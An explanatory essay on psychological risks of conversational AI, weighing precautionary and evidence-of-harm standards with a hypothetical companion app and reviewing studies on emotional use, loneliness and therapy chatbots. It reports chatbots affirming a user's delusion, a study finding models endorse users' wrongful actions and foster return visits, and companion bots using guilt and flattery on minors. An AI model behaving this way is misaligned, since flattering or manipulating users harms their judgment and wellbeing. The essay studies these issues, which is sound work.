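# Who bears the burden of proof for the psychological safety of conversational AI

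## What it means to carry the burden of proof for a chatbot's effects on its users

Chatbots are computer programs that converse in ordinary language. The best known, among them OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, run on large language models, which generate text by predicting what is likely to come next. People use them to write emails and finish homework. Some also turn to them for comfort, company, intimacy or help with mental distress, which counts as emotional use whatever purpose the maker sold the product for.

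Researchers do not yet know how emotional use of chatbots affects people over months or years. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes growing evidence that chatbot use is correlated with emotional harm, but little population-wide evidence that one causes the other. It also cites studies in which users became less lonely or less depressed, though most were small and lasted only days or weeks. Chatbots are already on sale, so while the evidence is inconclusive, a legislature, a regulator, a court or the company itself has to decide whether a chatbot is sold as it is, sold with restrictions or kept off the market. People who disagree about which of these should be the default usually argue about the burden of proof. Some hold that makers should have to show that their chatbots are safe, and others that critics should have to show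 that the chatbots cause harm.

### Five questions in one phrase

Whoever bears the burden of proof on a question must supply evidence, and loses on that question if the evidence falls short. In debates about chatbots, the phrase often means more than this. Someone who wants to "put the burden on the companies" may be answering any of five questions, and two people can agree on one of them and disagree on the other four.

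Part of the burden of proof is the duty to produce evidence. Makers hold the conversation logs and control the product, while outside researchers, as JCOTS points out, have to gather their own data slowly and often indirectly. That is a good reason to make companies do the studies, though the logs alone may not settle much. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), an analysis of the company's own transcripts, acknowledges that it could not determine whether Claude had changed anyone's mind or whom the person would have asked instead. To find that out, a company would have to follow its users after the conversation ends.

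The burden of proof includes two legal duties. The burden of production is the duty to come forward with evidence, and the party with the burden of persuasion loses if the evidence does not convince. A law can impose only the first on a company, by requiring it to run a study but leaving the product on sale if the results are inconclusive. With a technology this new, many studies will be inconclusive, so the burden of persuasion will often decide the outcome.

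The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before the burden counts as met. Civil courts generally require a claim to be more likely true than not, and criminal courts require much stronger proof. If a chatbot's maker had to prove safety only to a very low standard, one small trial might be enough, and the rule would change little even though it sounds strict.

People also disagree about whether a party must show no harm, acceptable risk, or net benefit. Suppose a million people use a chatbot for a year, and it leaves 30,000 less lonely and 300 seriously worse off. A maker who had to show no harm would fail. If the law accepted any risk of serious harm below 1 in 1,000, the maker would pass, since the rate is 3 in 10,000. Under a net benefit test, someone would have to judge whether relief for 100 lonely people outweighs one serious injury, and no trial can answer that.

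Timing is the last of the five. Proof can be required before launch, after launch, or only after an injury. Tests before launch protect the public but cannot show the effects of a year of daily use. Evidence gathered after launch comes from real users, who bear the risk while researchers collect it. Chatbots also change after launch. JCOTS warns that a chatbot in 2022 can differ so much from the same chatbot in 2024 that older findings may not be reliable. Proof that a maker supplied at launch may therefore not apply to the current version.

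### Two standards and an invented product

A precautionary standard allows or requires a product to be restricted before anyone has proved that it causes harm. In the strong form of this standard, the restriction lasts until the maker shows that the product is safe. Under an evidence-of-harm standard, the product stays on sale until a regulator, a researcher or an injured person shows that it causes harm.

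Under strong precaution, the maker must produce evidence of safety before launch and loses if the evidence is inconclusive. An evidence-of-harm standard puts both burdens on the critic, who can seldom start before launch and often starts after an injury. Neither standard specifies how strong the proof must be or what counts as safe, and those details can matter as much as which standard applies. Under milder forms of precaution, a regulator may impose limits once it has some credible reason for concern. JCOTS takes this milder position, recommending legislation because of the harms already visible while conceding that the science is still developing.

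Fern, a hypothetical companion app, remembers earlier conversations, sends a message every morning and answers at any hour. Its maker has tested it on 200 volunteers for two weeks, and none came to serious harm.

At launch, an evidence-of-harm standard lets Fern go on sale because nobody has shown that it causes harm. The maker would not even have needed to run the trial. Strong precaution keeps Fern off the market because the trial is weak evidence of safety. None of the 200 participants came to harm, but the true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 in a million users, and two weeks is too short for a slow harm to appear. A regulator with milder powers might allow Fern for adults but not for children.

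Some months later, a man enters hospital convinced that his neighbors are spying on him. He had discussed the idea with Fern every night for weeks, and Fern had agreed. Under an evidence-of-harm standard, his case is a reason to investigate, but Fern stays on sale because he might have fallen ill without it. Psychiatrists face the same uncertainty in real cases. *Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D.*, given to a US House subcommittee in November 2025, said it remained unclear whether chatbots can cause delusional spirals or only contribute to them in people already at risk. Under milder precaution, the regulator can act at once, for instance by ordering the maker to switch off Fern's long-term memory until more evidence is available. Under strong precaution, Fern would not yet be on sale, so such a case would have to come from a trial or another country, and it would give the regulator one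 more reason to refuse approval.

A university then runs a three-month study in which 400 people use Fern and 400 do not. Twenty users and sixteen non-users develop severe distress. Chance could easily produce this difference of one percentage point, and the data are consistent with anything from Fern preventing about two cases per hundred users to Fern causing about four. Under an evidence-of-harm standard, Fern stays on sale, and its maker can truthfully announce that the study found no significant harm. Under strong precaution, Fern stays off the market because the same study has not ruled out four cases per hundred. Under milder precaution, the regulator will have to improvise unless the law says whether the limit on Fern's memory lapses after such a study.

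A larger sample does not always make a result conclusive. The Jed Foundation, an American charity that works to prevent youth suicide, surveyed more than 5,500 students and found that those who turned to AI when distressed were more likely to report poor mental health. Its research director, Kayla Anderson, said in NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) that the data could not show whether chatbots were making students worse or students already in distress were seeking them out.

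### Companion, therapy and general-purpose chatbots

Fern is an easy case in one respect, because its maker sells it as a companion. Wei distinguishes three types of product. A companion chatbot, such as Replika, is meant to maintain a personal relationship with its user, as a friend, partner or fictional character. A therapy chatbot is meant to provide mental health support, though few have been clinically tested. A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude, is meant for many tasks, and some people also use it for emotional reasons.

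The makers of companion and therapy chatbots invite emotional use, so a regulator can reasonably ask them for evidence that it is safe. But most emotional use seems to happen with other chatbots. JCOTS cites the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that only 5% of people who used AI for emotional support had used a chatbot marketed for companionship. It also cites a 2025 British survey of teenagers who used AI companions, in which the favorite "companion" was ChatGPT. JCOTS therefore concludes that the distinction between companion chatbots and others is not meaningful for policy.

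The type of product does help a regulator judge risk. In a test described in the same report, general-purpose chatbots responded appropriately to adolescent mental health emergencies more than 80% of the time, and companion chatbots only 22% of the time. But a law that covers only companion chatbots will miss most users.

If Fern's maker had sold it as an assistant for email and homework, each of the five questions would be harder. The maker could say that it never promised comfort and so has nothing to prove. That argument carries weight in medical-device law, which depends on the use a maker intends. A ban would affect every user, including the majority who only want their emails written. Restricting only emotional use would require detecting it, and people do not say when they are using a chatbot that way. JCOTS describes a six-month study in which participants often went through "relational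 drift", beginning with a task and gradually moving into something more intimate. The maker would have to show that its product is safe for a use it did not offer, among people it cannot easily identify.

### How many people use chatbots this way

The most careful figures for American adults come from the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026. Ten percent said they ever used chatbots "for emotional support or advice", and 4% for companionship. About half of adults use chatbots, so the shares among users are 20% and 8%. One person can answer yes to both questions, so the 14% given by JCOTS, apparently the sum of the two, is probably too high. Adults under 30 are twice as likely as adults overall to get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional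 support*.

Other surveys give higher numbers, mostly because they define the category more broadly or count a different group. The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University put the figure at 27% of American adults who use the internet, but its category included people seeking entertainment, according to Newsday. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, reported a study in which nearly a third of adults who use generative AI had used it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. These last two figures are shares of users, so the comparable Pew figure is 20%.

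Estimates for young people vary even more. A Pew survey of American teenagers found that 12% used chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 19.2% for ages 12 to 21 in November 2025, up from 13.1% a year earlier. In England, the figure was nearly 3% of the adolescents surveyed, and markedly higher among vulnerable groups (Sandle 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support*). In the Jed Foundation's survey, nearly two-thirds of students used chatbots for schoolwork and also used them either for company or when stressed, lonely, anxious or overwhelmed. Those students came from 21 schools and districts enrolled in the foundation's own program, so they are not nationally representative.

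Question wording probably explains a good part of this spread. RAND asked about advice or help when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed". A 15-year-old told NPR that he kept asking ChatGPT before a chemistry test whether he would be OK. He would count under RAND's question but might well say no if asked whether he used AI for mental health support.

Such use appears much rarer in company logs. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* reports that relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages in OpenAI's 2025 study of ChatGPT, and games and role-play 0.4%. OpenAI's researchers called the personal share "fairly small", according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*. Anthropic found in spring 2026 that users sought personal guidance, including on careers and money, in about 6% of sampled conversations with Claude. Relationships were the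 topic in 12% of those, or roughly 0.7% of all conversations sampled.

Surveys and logs can both be right, because surveys count people and logs count messages or conversations. If 100 users each send 100 messages a month, and 20 of them each use ten of those messages to talk about a breakup or a bad week, a survey would find emotional use among 20% of users, while the logs would show it in 2% of messages. Those figures are close to what Pew and OpenAI report. Log results also depend on how a classifier sorts each message, and Wei cautions that the companies' categories may not capture all mental health use. Even a small share can amount to many messages, since 1.9% of 2.5 billion messages a day is more than 47 million.

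For the burden of proof, the surveys are the better guide to how many people a mistake could affect. Neither source gives a good count of people who talk to a chatbot for hours every day, and some research cited by JCOTS links longer use to a greater likelihood of harm.

### The harms and benefits in dispute

Critics of the present default point to five main harms:

- A chatbot may miss the signs that a user is in crisis, or respond in a way that increases the danger.
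- It may reinforce a delusion by agreeing with it, night after night.
- A user may develop emotional reliance, which is dependence on a chatbot for support to the detriment of the person's relationships, duties or wellbeing.
- Conversations with a chatbot may displace friends and family, and leave a person less practiced at dealing with people who disagree.
- A chatbot may draw a minor into sexual conversation, or use guilt and flattery to keep the minor talking.

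Several of these stem from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and flatter its user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

Defenders point to benefits that Wei also acknowledges. Chatbots give cheap and immediate information about mental health, and can refer people to human care. They let people think aloud without being judged and rehearse difficult conversations. Some users feel less lonely, at least at first, and in some trials therapy chatbots have eased depression and anxiety. In RAND's survey, 92% of the young people who sought a chatbot's advice called it somewhat or very helpful. The researchers added that this may reflect flattery more than good advice, so it is weak evidence that the advice helped.

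Access is a stronger argument. Anthropic found that people told Claude they had come to it because they could not reach or afford a professional. In a national survey of people aged 13 to 24 by the Jed Foundation and Surgo Health, 12% had used generative AI for their mental health, and 65% of those users said they did so because they had no one they trusted to confide in. A therapist may be the wrong comparison for people in that position, since without the chatbot they would often have no help at all.

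## How precaution and proof of harm trade one mistake against another

A regulator who must decide about a chatbot before the evidence is conclusive can make two mistakes: leaving a harmful product on sale (a false negative) or restricting one that would have done more good than harm (a false positive). With a given body of evidence, a rule that makes one mistake rarer generally makes the other more common. A society that adopts a precautionary standard accepts more needless restrictions in order to miss fewer harms, while one that adopts an evidence-of-harm standard accepts the opposite trade.

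### Versions of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle comes from environmental policy. Governments agreed on its best-known version in 1992, as Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. Under it, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Principle 15 does not assign the burden of proof to anyone, so a government could follow it and still expect critics to supply most of the evidence.

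In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, in Wisconsin, and went further. The Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Statement* applies precaution to any threat of harm to health or the environment and places the burden of proof on the proponent of an activity. The participants did not specify how strong the proof must be. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the proponent has only to reach some threshold of proof, and critics are wrong when they assume that safety must be proved with certainty. Whether a two-week trial on 200 volunteers would be enough for Fern, the invented companion app, depends on where that threshold lies.

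The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) places the burden of proof on producers only in some cases. Products such as drugs, pesticides and food additives need approval before sale, and the law treats these substances as hazardous until businesses have done the required scientific work. With other products, consumers or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger. The Commission accepted that a particular measure could shift the burden to a producer, but refused to make this a general rule. It also wanted precautionary measures to be proportionate, to take account of the drawbacks of both acting and not acting, and to change as the science develops. A companion app that makes no medical claims generally needs no prior approval, so under these guidelines its maker would carry the burden only if officials decided the case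 warranted it.

A rule can put the burden of proof on a product's maker without banning the product. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) describes several versions of the principle distinguished by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. One requires a risky activity to use the best available technology unless its proponents show that it poses no appreciable risk. The strictest prohibits the activity unless they show this. Under the technology rule, Fern could go on sale with the best crisis detection available, and its maker would have to show that Fern poses no appreciable risk only if it wanted to leave that feature out.

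According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2015), most experts agree that the precautionary principle does not in itself call for bans or a reversed burden of proof. Someone who invokes it against chatbots still has to say who must prove what, and what happens in the meantime.

### A threshold for restriction

Decision theory gives a simple rule for choosing between the two mistakes. Let p be the probability that a product does more harm than good, H the loss from allowing a harmful product, and B the loss from restricting a beneficial one. Allowing the product has an expected loss of p × H. Restricting it has an expected loss of (1 − p) × B. The regulator should restrict when allowing has the larger expected loss, which is when

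p > B / (B + H).

Suppose that needlessly restricting Fern would reduce wellbeing by 1 unit, and that leaving a harmful Fern on sale would reduce it by 9. The threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 0.1, so the regulator should restrict Fern if she puts the chance of net harm above 10%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5, and she should restrict Fern only if it is more likely than not to do net harm. At a 20% chance of net harm, she would restrict Fern in the first case and leave it on sale in the second. Two people can therefore agree on the evidence about Fern and still disagree about whether it should be on sale, because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

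The threshold is also a standard of proof. At a threshold of 0.1, Fern's maker has to convince the regulator that the chance of net harm is no more than 10%. Requiring critics to be 90% sure of harm would make sense only if a needless restriction were nine times as bad as a missed harm. Anyone who asks for conclusive proof before restricting chatbots is committed to a similar weighting of the two mistakes.

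People need a burden of proof because they disagree about p, B and H. If they agreed, they could decide using the formula alone.

### What the formula leaves out

With chatbots, p itself is in dispute. A regulator who has no idea of the probability might call it 0.5, but then she would restrict every product for which H exceeds B, and her calculation would look more precise than the guess behind it. Some philosophers drop p altogether. Under the maximin rule, a regulator picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, so with H = 9 and B = 1 she would restrict Fern even if the chance of harm were one in a million. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner would therefore limit maximin to cases that meet several conditions, one of which is that people care relatively little about the gains they would give up by playing safe. That condition seems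 to fail here, since many people who turn to a chatbot for comfort care a great deal about what they would lose.

The formula also adds up losses without regard to who suffers them. Small benefits for 30,000 people can cancel out a disaster for 300, and nothing in p, B or H shows whether those 300 were children or people already in danger. The formula also doesn't distinguish reversible losses, such as a chatbot being taken off sale by mistake, from irreversible ones, such as a death. A regulator could increase H to account for irreversibility, but how much to increase it is a moral judgment.

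Regulators often have options between allowing a product and banning it. Suppose that switching off Fern's long-term memory would prevent two-thirds of the harm if Fern is harmful, and lose a tenth of the benefit if it is not. At p = 0.1, with B = 1 and H = 9, allowing Fern and banning it each have an expected loss of 0.9, while selling it without memory has an expected loss of 0.39. On these numbers, selling it without memory is the best of the three options whenever p is between about 2% and 23%, so a regulator can choose it while still very unsure whether Fern is harmful. The European Commission likewise advised officials to consider less restrictive alternatives, such as reduced exposure or recommendations for people at particular risk.

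The chance to learn more can also change the decision. Suppose that Fern would be on sale for ten years, with any losses spread evenly, and that a one-year study would settle whether it does net harm. At p = 0.2, a ten-year ban has an expected loss of 0.8. If the study needs ordinary customers, the regulator could allow Fern for a year and then act on the result, for an expected loss of 0.18. This is better than the ban, even though p is twice the threshold. If a trial could answer the question while Fern stayed off the market, a year's delay would have an expected loss of 0.08, ignoring any harm to the volunteers. Precaution therefore loses much less when a trial can settle the question than when only widespread use can. Real studies are seldom so conclusive, and a regulator may find it hard to withdraw a product after a year of sales.

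In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) sets two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats above the upper one, and tests first in between. The thresholds depend partly on how reliable and how risky the test is.

### Why no evidence threshold is value-free

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists cannot decide whether evidence is sufficient without making value judgments, which means that values cannot be kept out of assessments of harm and left to the political decision afterwards. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, people should demand more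 confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, applied the argument to studies of whether dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Researchers must choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between exposed and unexposed animals must be to count as an effect. A strict level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms, so it tends toward too little regulation, while a lax level tends toward too much. Only a better or larger study reduces both errors, and a two-year study of 200 rats already cost about $3 million.

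Studies of chatbots involve the same trade-off. Suppose Fern raises the rate of severe distress from 4% to 5%, and researchers compare 400 users with 400 non-users. If they set their test so that a harmless product would fail it 5% of the time, they have about a 17% chance of detecting the harm. If they accept false alarms 20% of the time, that chance rises to about 44%. Researchers can use statistics to estimate how likely each mistake is, but not to decide which is worse. Calls to act on "minimum viable evidence" in the debate over social media rest on similar reasoning.

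Values also enter before anyone runs a test. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a dioxin study that became central to regulation. Pathologists later reread its rat liver slides twice, once for the US Environmental Protection Agency and once for the paper industry, and the three readings differed. The seven pathologists who did the industry's reading in 1990 could not readily agree and resorted to majority votes. Douglas points out that calling every borderline growth harmless will tend to understate the danger, while calling every one cancerous will tend to overstate it. Chatbot researchers have borderline cases too, such as a message about giving up that might refer to an exam or to suicide.

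Some philosophers reply that scientists should report how strong the evidence is and let others decide whether it is enough. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value. Douglas answers more practically that officials never see many of the judgments scientists make along the way, so they cannot make those judgments themselves. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) concede in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* that a recent critic has defeated some formulations of the argument, but maintain that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

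The critics are right that some ways of reporting results are better than others. If the university that studied Fern announces "no significant harm", it has chosen a threshold for everyone. If it publishes the full range, from about two fewer cases per hundred users to about four more, a regulator can apply her own threshold, although the researchers will still have decided what counted as severe distress.

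### Sunstein's objection and a lonely adult

Sunstein accepts weak versions of the precautionary principle such as Rio's, which he considers obvious but useful against people who demand certainty. He objects to the strong version, which requires a government to regulate whenever there is a possible risk to health, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. Regulation creates risks of its own, so applying this rule consistently would rule out both regulating and not regulating. Slow drug approval protects patients from badly tested medicines, but it also keeps them from getting good ones. Some studies have linked antidepressants to a small risk of breast cancer, yet going without antidepressants can be dangerous too.

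A 60-year-old widower who lives alone and cannot get a therapist might talk to a chatbot called Fern every evening. He might become dependent on Fern or stop calling his brother. But if a regulator withdraws Fern, he may have nobody to talk to, which could also do him serious harm. Strong precaution therefore rules out both leaving him with Fern and taking it away. Milder measures also carry risks, since a company that fears lawsuits may make its chatbot break off conversations that were helping.

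Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give clear advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others. This is plausible for chatbots. A harmful conversation leaves a transcript that a newspaper can print, but there is no record of an evening the widower spends alone because Fern is gone. Withdrawing Fern a year after launch would also take away something he relies on, whereas refusing to allow the launch would deny him something he has never had. So even someone who accepts Sunstein's objection has a reason to settle as much as possible before launch.

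Defenders of precaution reply that most versions of the principle apply only to severe dangers, and that the risks of acting and of not acting are seldom equal. Sunstein counters that many of the principle's most enthusiastic supporters hold the strong version. Defenders also point to history, where they find many cases of harm from late action and relatively few of useful technologies held back by excessive caution. That record comes largely from hazards such as asbestos, which often hurt people who got little from the product. The person a companion chatbot puts at risk is often the same person who benefits from it, so this history is weaker evidence for chatbots.

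The philosopher Daniel Steel gives the most developed reply in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that a precaution must be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the rule used to justify it does not also count against it, and efficient if it is the least burdensome of the consistent options. He rejects applying precaution only above some minimum level of evidence, because the harms of a restriction may reach that level too.

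Suppose the rule is that a regulator should prevent any action for which there is some scientific evidence of severe psychological harm. If there is such evidence both against Fern and against cutting isolated people off from it, a ban fails Steel's consistency test. The regulator must then require stronger evidence or choose a milder measure. Switching off Fern's memory might pass if there is no comparable evidence that losing this feature severely harms users like the widower. Steel's approach can therefore guide a decision about him, and it will often favor a partial restriction over a ban.

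But the advice depends on which harms researchers have studied. If they have studied harm from using Fern but not from losing it, a ban will look consistent simply because nobody checked. A regulator who relies on Steel's test therefore needs evidence about what happens to people after a restriction.

The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* raises another concern, that the same potential harm may be counted two or three times, because Steel wants precaution to influence how scientists weigh evidence, how governments choose decision rules and how regulators apply them. In the threshold formula, for example, a regulator who sets H = 9 has already allowed for the seriousness of the harm by lowering the threshold to 0.1. If scientists have also inflated p as a precaution, she will restrict products that, by her own values, she would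 allow if p were accurate. Scientists can avoid this by stating which cautious assumptions they made and how much those assumptions changed the result.

### Children and adults

The same evidence can justify restricting a chatbot for children and leaving it on sale to adults. Suppose the probability of harm, p, is 0.2 for both groups. If a missed harm to a child is nine times as bad as a needless restriction, the threshold is 0.1 and the regulator should restrict the chatbot for children. If the two mistakes are equally bad for adults, the threshold is 0.5 and the regulator should not restrict it for them. A missed harm may well be worse for children, because they are still learning how to form relationships and have longer to live with any damage.

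Consent also matters. Some philosophers defend precaution as an extension of the harm principle, which roughly allows a government to restrict people's liberty only to prevent harm to others. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the principle normally applies only to risks that people have not taken voluntarily. An adult who understands what Fern is and chooses to use it has a claim to be left alone that a 12-year-old does not have. For that adult, precaution might mean a clear warning about what researchers do not yet know.

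This contrast has exceptions on both sides. A man who first asked for help with emails and gradually became attached to nightly conversations did not choose that risk when he started, and someone with a delusion may be unable to weigh it. B may also be large for some children, since a teenager who has no one else to confide in could lose as much as the widower.

### Who gains from ignorance

The value of p depends on the evidence, and the choice of default affects how much evidence there will be. If a product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise, its maker has a reason not to look for harm, because a study can only make its position worse. A maker that has to show safety, however, has a reason to investigate. This is one of the best arguments for putting at least the burden of production on companies, and it holds even for someone who thinks Fern is probably harmless.

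Strong precaution creates the opposite temptation, because a product's opponents and competitors gain from doubt when inconclusive evidence keeps it off the market. Sunstein notes that European farmers have invoked precaution against American rivals, who are more likely to grow genetically modified crops. A therapy company might invoke it against a cheap chatbot. Whichever default a legislature chooses, some party will benefit from ignorance, and should not control the research.

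Requiring makers to pay for studies does not solve this if the makers also design the studies and interpret the results. In the dioxin case, a chemical company's toxicologists did the original study, and an industry with a stake in the outcome commissioned the 1990 reading, after which Maine relaxed its regulation. Douglas does not show that anyone acted in bad faith. Pathologists can honestly disagree about a borderline slide, so it matters who chooses them. For chatbots, a law could require the maker to pay for the research and hand over its logs, while researchers with no stake in the outcome design the study, judge the borderline cases and publish what they find.

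## What studies show about chatbots and mental health

A regulator can draw on two kinds of study to estimate the probability that a chatbot does more harm than good. In a randomized trial, researchers assign people to groups by chance. The groups should start out alike, so a later difference between them comes either from what the researchers varied or from luck. In an observational study, researchers record what people choose to do. They can follow more people for longer, but the patterns they find may have causes other than the chatbot. Most trials of chatbots have lasted only weeks, and the evidence on delusions comes from observational studies.

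### Loneliness and everyday use

Researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each combining a way of talking (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice) with a type of topic (free choice, a daily personal question or a daily impersonal one). They measured loneliness, contact with other people, compulsive use and emotional dependence, by which they meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress at being without it.

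After four weeks, participants were slightly less lonely on average but also socialized slightly less. Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so neither change can be attributed to it. The researchers acknowledge that holidays or the time of year could have had the same effect.

The trial is better suited to comparing versions of ChatGPT, which differed little in their effects. After adjusting for daily use, people with the engaging voice scored 0.03 points lower than people who typed on a 1-to-4 loneliness scale, and 0.11 points lower on a 1-to-5 scale of emotional dependence. People who discussed personal topics ended up 0.03 points lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but less dependent. Adjusting for daily use weakens the randomization, because the version affected how long people talked. Those who typed averaged 4.35 minutes a day and those with the engaging voice 6.16, so a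 comparison at six minutes a day is between unusually keen text users and typical voice users.

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their scores at the start. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to talk for longer. A participant whose marriage broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. The average participant also used ChatGPT for only about five minutes a day, and the heaviest user for under 28 minutes, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

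In a companion analysis, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's own logs to study much heavier users. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and tracked about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for three months. Most people used ChatGPT in neutral or practical ways, and a small group produced a disproportionate share of the emotional conversations. The researchers also collected 4,076 survey responses, in which heavy users were only slightly more likely than others to consider ChatGPT a friend. The survey was voluntary and appeared only on ChatGPT's website, although the voice mode had first launched on phones. The analysis cannot establish how the emotional conversations affected the people who had them.

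A larger trial by the UK's AI Security Institute involved only one conversation per person. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British participants talk for 20 minutes to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 76% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 60% of the control group. Discussing a problem briefly lowered wellbeing, but the two groups' wellbeing did not differ by the follow-up.

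About 95% of participants came back for the follow-up, so the study is good evidence that one such conversation does the average adult no more lasting good or harm than a chat about hobbies. It is much weaker evidence that ChatGPT is safe, because the researchers screened every response and replaced any that looked harmful. Without that filter, 22 participants, or about 1%, would have seen at least one potentially harmful response. The researchers also chose a single session with the general population, partly for ethical reasons, so they did not test the intensive use or the crises that worry critics most.

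*Living with AI Companions* (2026) covers a much longer period. It reports two surveys, about a year apart, of people who used Character.AI, a service on which users talk to fictional characters. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower wellbeing, apparently because those users had less contact with other people. But losing touch with friends may itself make people feel worse and lead them to use a companion chatbot. Only 439 of the original 1,182 participants answered the second survey. The researchers corrected for this statistically, but any such correction rests on assumptions about why the others dropped out. All participants were active users at the start, so the study could not compare them with similar people who had never tried a companion chatbot.

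### What sycophancy does to a user's judgment

The clearest experimental evidence of an unwelcome effect concerns sycophancy. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The researchers also gave the models 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers other forum members had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

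The researchers then measured the effects of such endorsement in three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the most realistic one, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behavior. On seven-point scales, those who talked to the endorsing chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict and read a single response. Telling participants that the response came from an AI rather than a person did not reduce these effects, and neither did a colder, more machine-like tone.

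The experiments assigned participants to chatbots at random, so the difference in the chatbots' responses caused the difference in judgment. But neither experiment included a neutral chatbot, so some of that difference may come from disapproval making people doubt themselves rather than from flattery making them surer. The researchers had tried neutral responses, but people often took them as approval. They measured intentions just after one conversation and did not follow participants to see whether any relationship suffered. The "dependence" in the paper's title refers to a 13% increase in how likely participants were to return to the chatbot for similar questions, which falls well short of emotional reliance.

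Participants also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and rated its responses higher, which supports the RAND researchers' caution that high ratings may reflect flattery.

### Trials of therapy chatbots

Evidence of benefit is strongest for chatbots built as therapy. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot on 210 adults who had depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. How much such a trial shows depends heavily on its comparison group, which here was people on a waiting list. Therabot's users improved significantly more than that group, both after four weeks of daily prompts and at eight weeks. They used it for an average of about six hours during the first four weeks.

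The Therabot trial compared the chatbot's users with people on a waiting list, who knew they were getting nothing, so it cannot separate the effect of the therapy from that of attention, hope or a daily routine. Heinz and colleagues call for a comparison with an active alternative. Staff also intervened 15 times over safety concerns, including suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate responses from Therabot, such as medical advice. The trial is therefore evidence for a supervised chatbot, and the maker of an unsupervised one could not rely on it to show that its product is safe.

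Researchers have also pooled smaller trials, expressing the gap between groups in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes an analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 participants. Chatbots reduced symptoms of depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19. The depression result means that the average chatbot user ended up with milder symptoms than about 60% of the comparison group, compared with 50% if chatbots had no effect. The studies mostly lasted between two and eight weeks and compared chatbots with alternatives ranging from waiting lists to self-help books.

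*The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* reports an effect on depression of 0.40 standard deviations, from ten studies with 1,301 participants, but almost no effect on anxiety. Results varied across the depression trials by more than chance would explain, so 0.40 is an average over chatbots that probably differ in effectiveness. A maker could not claim that figure for its own chatbot without testing it in a trial.

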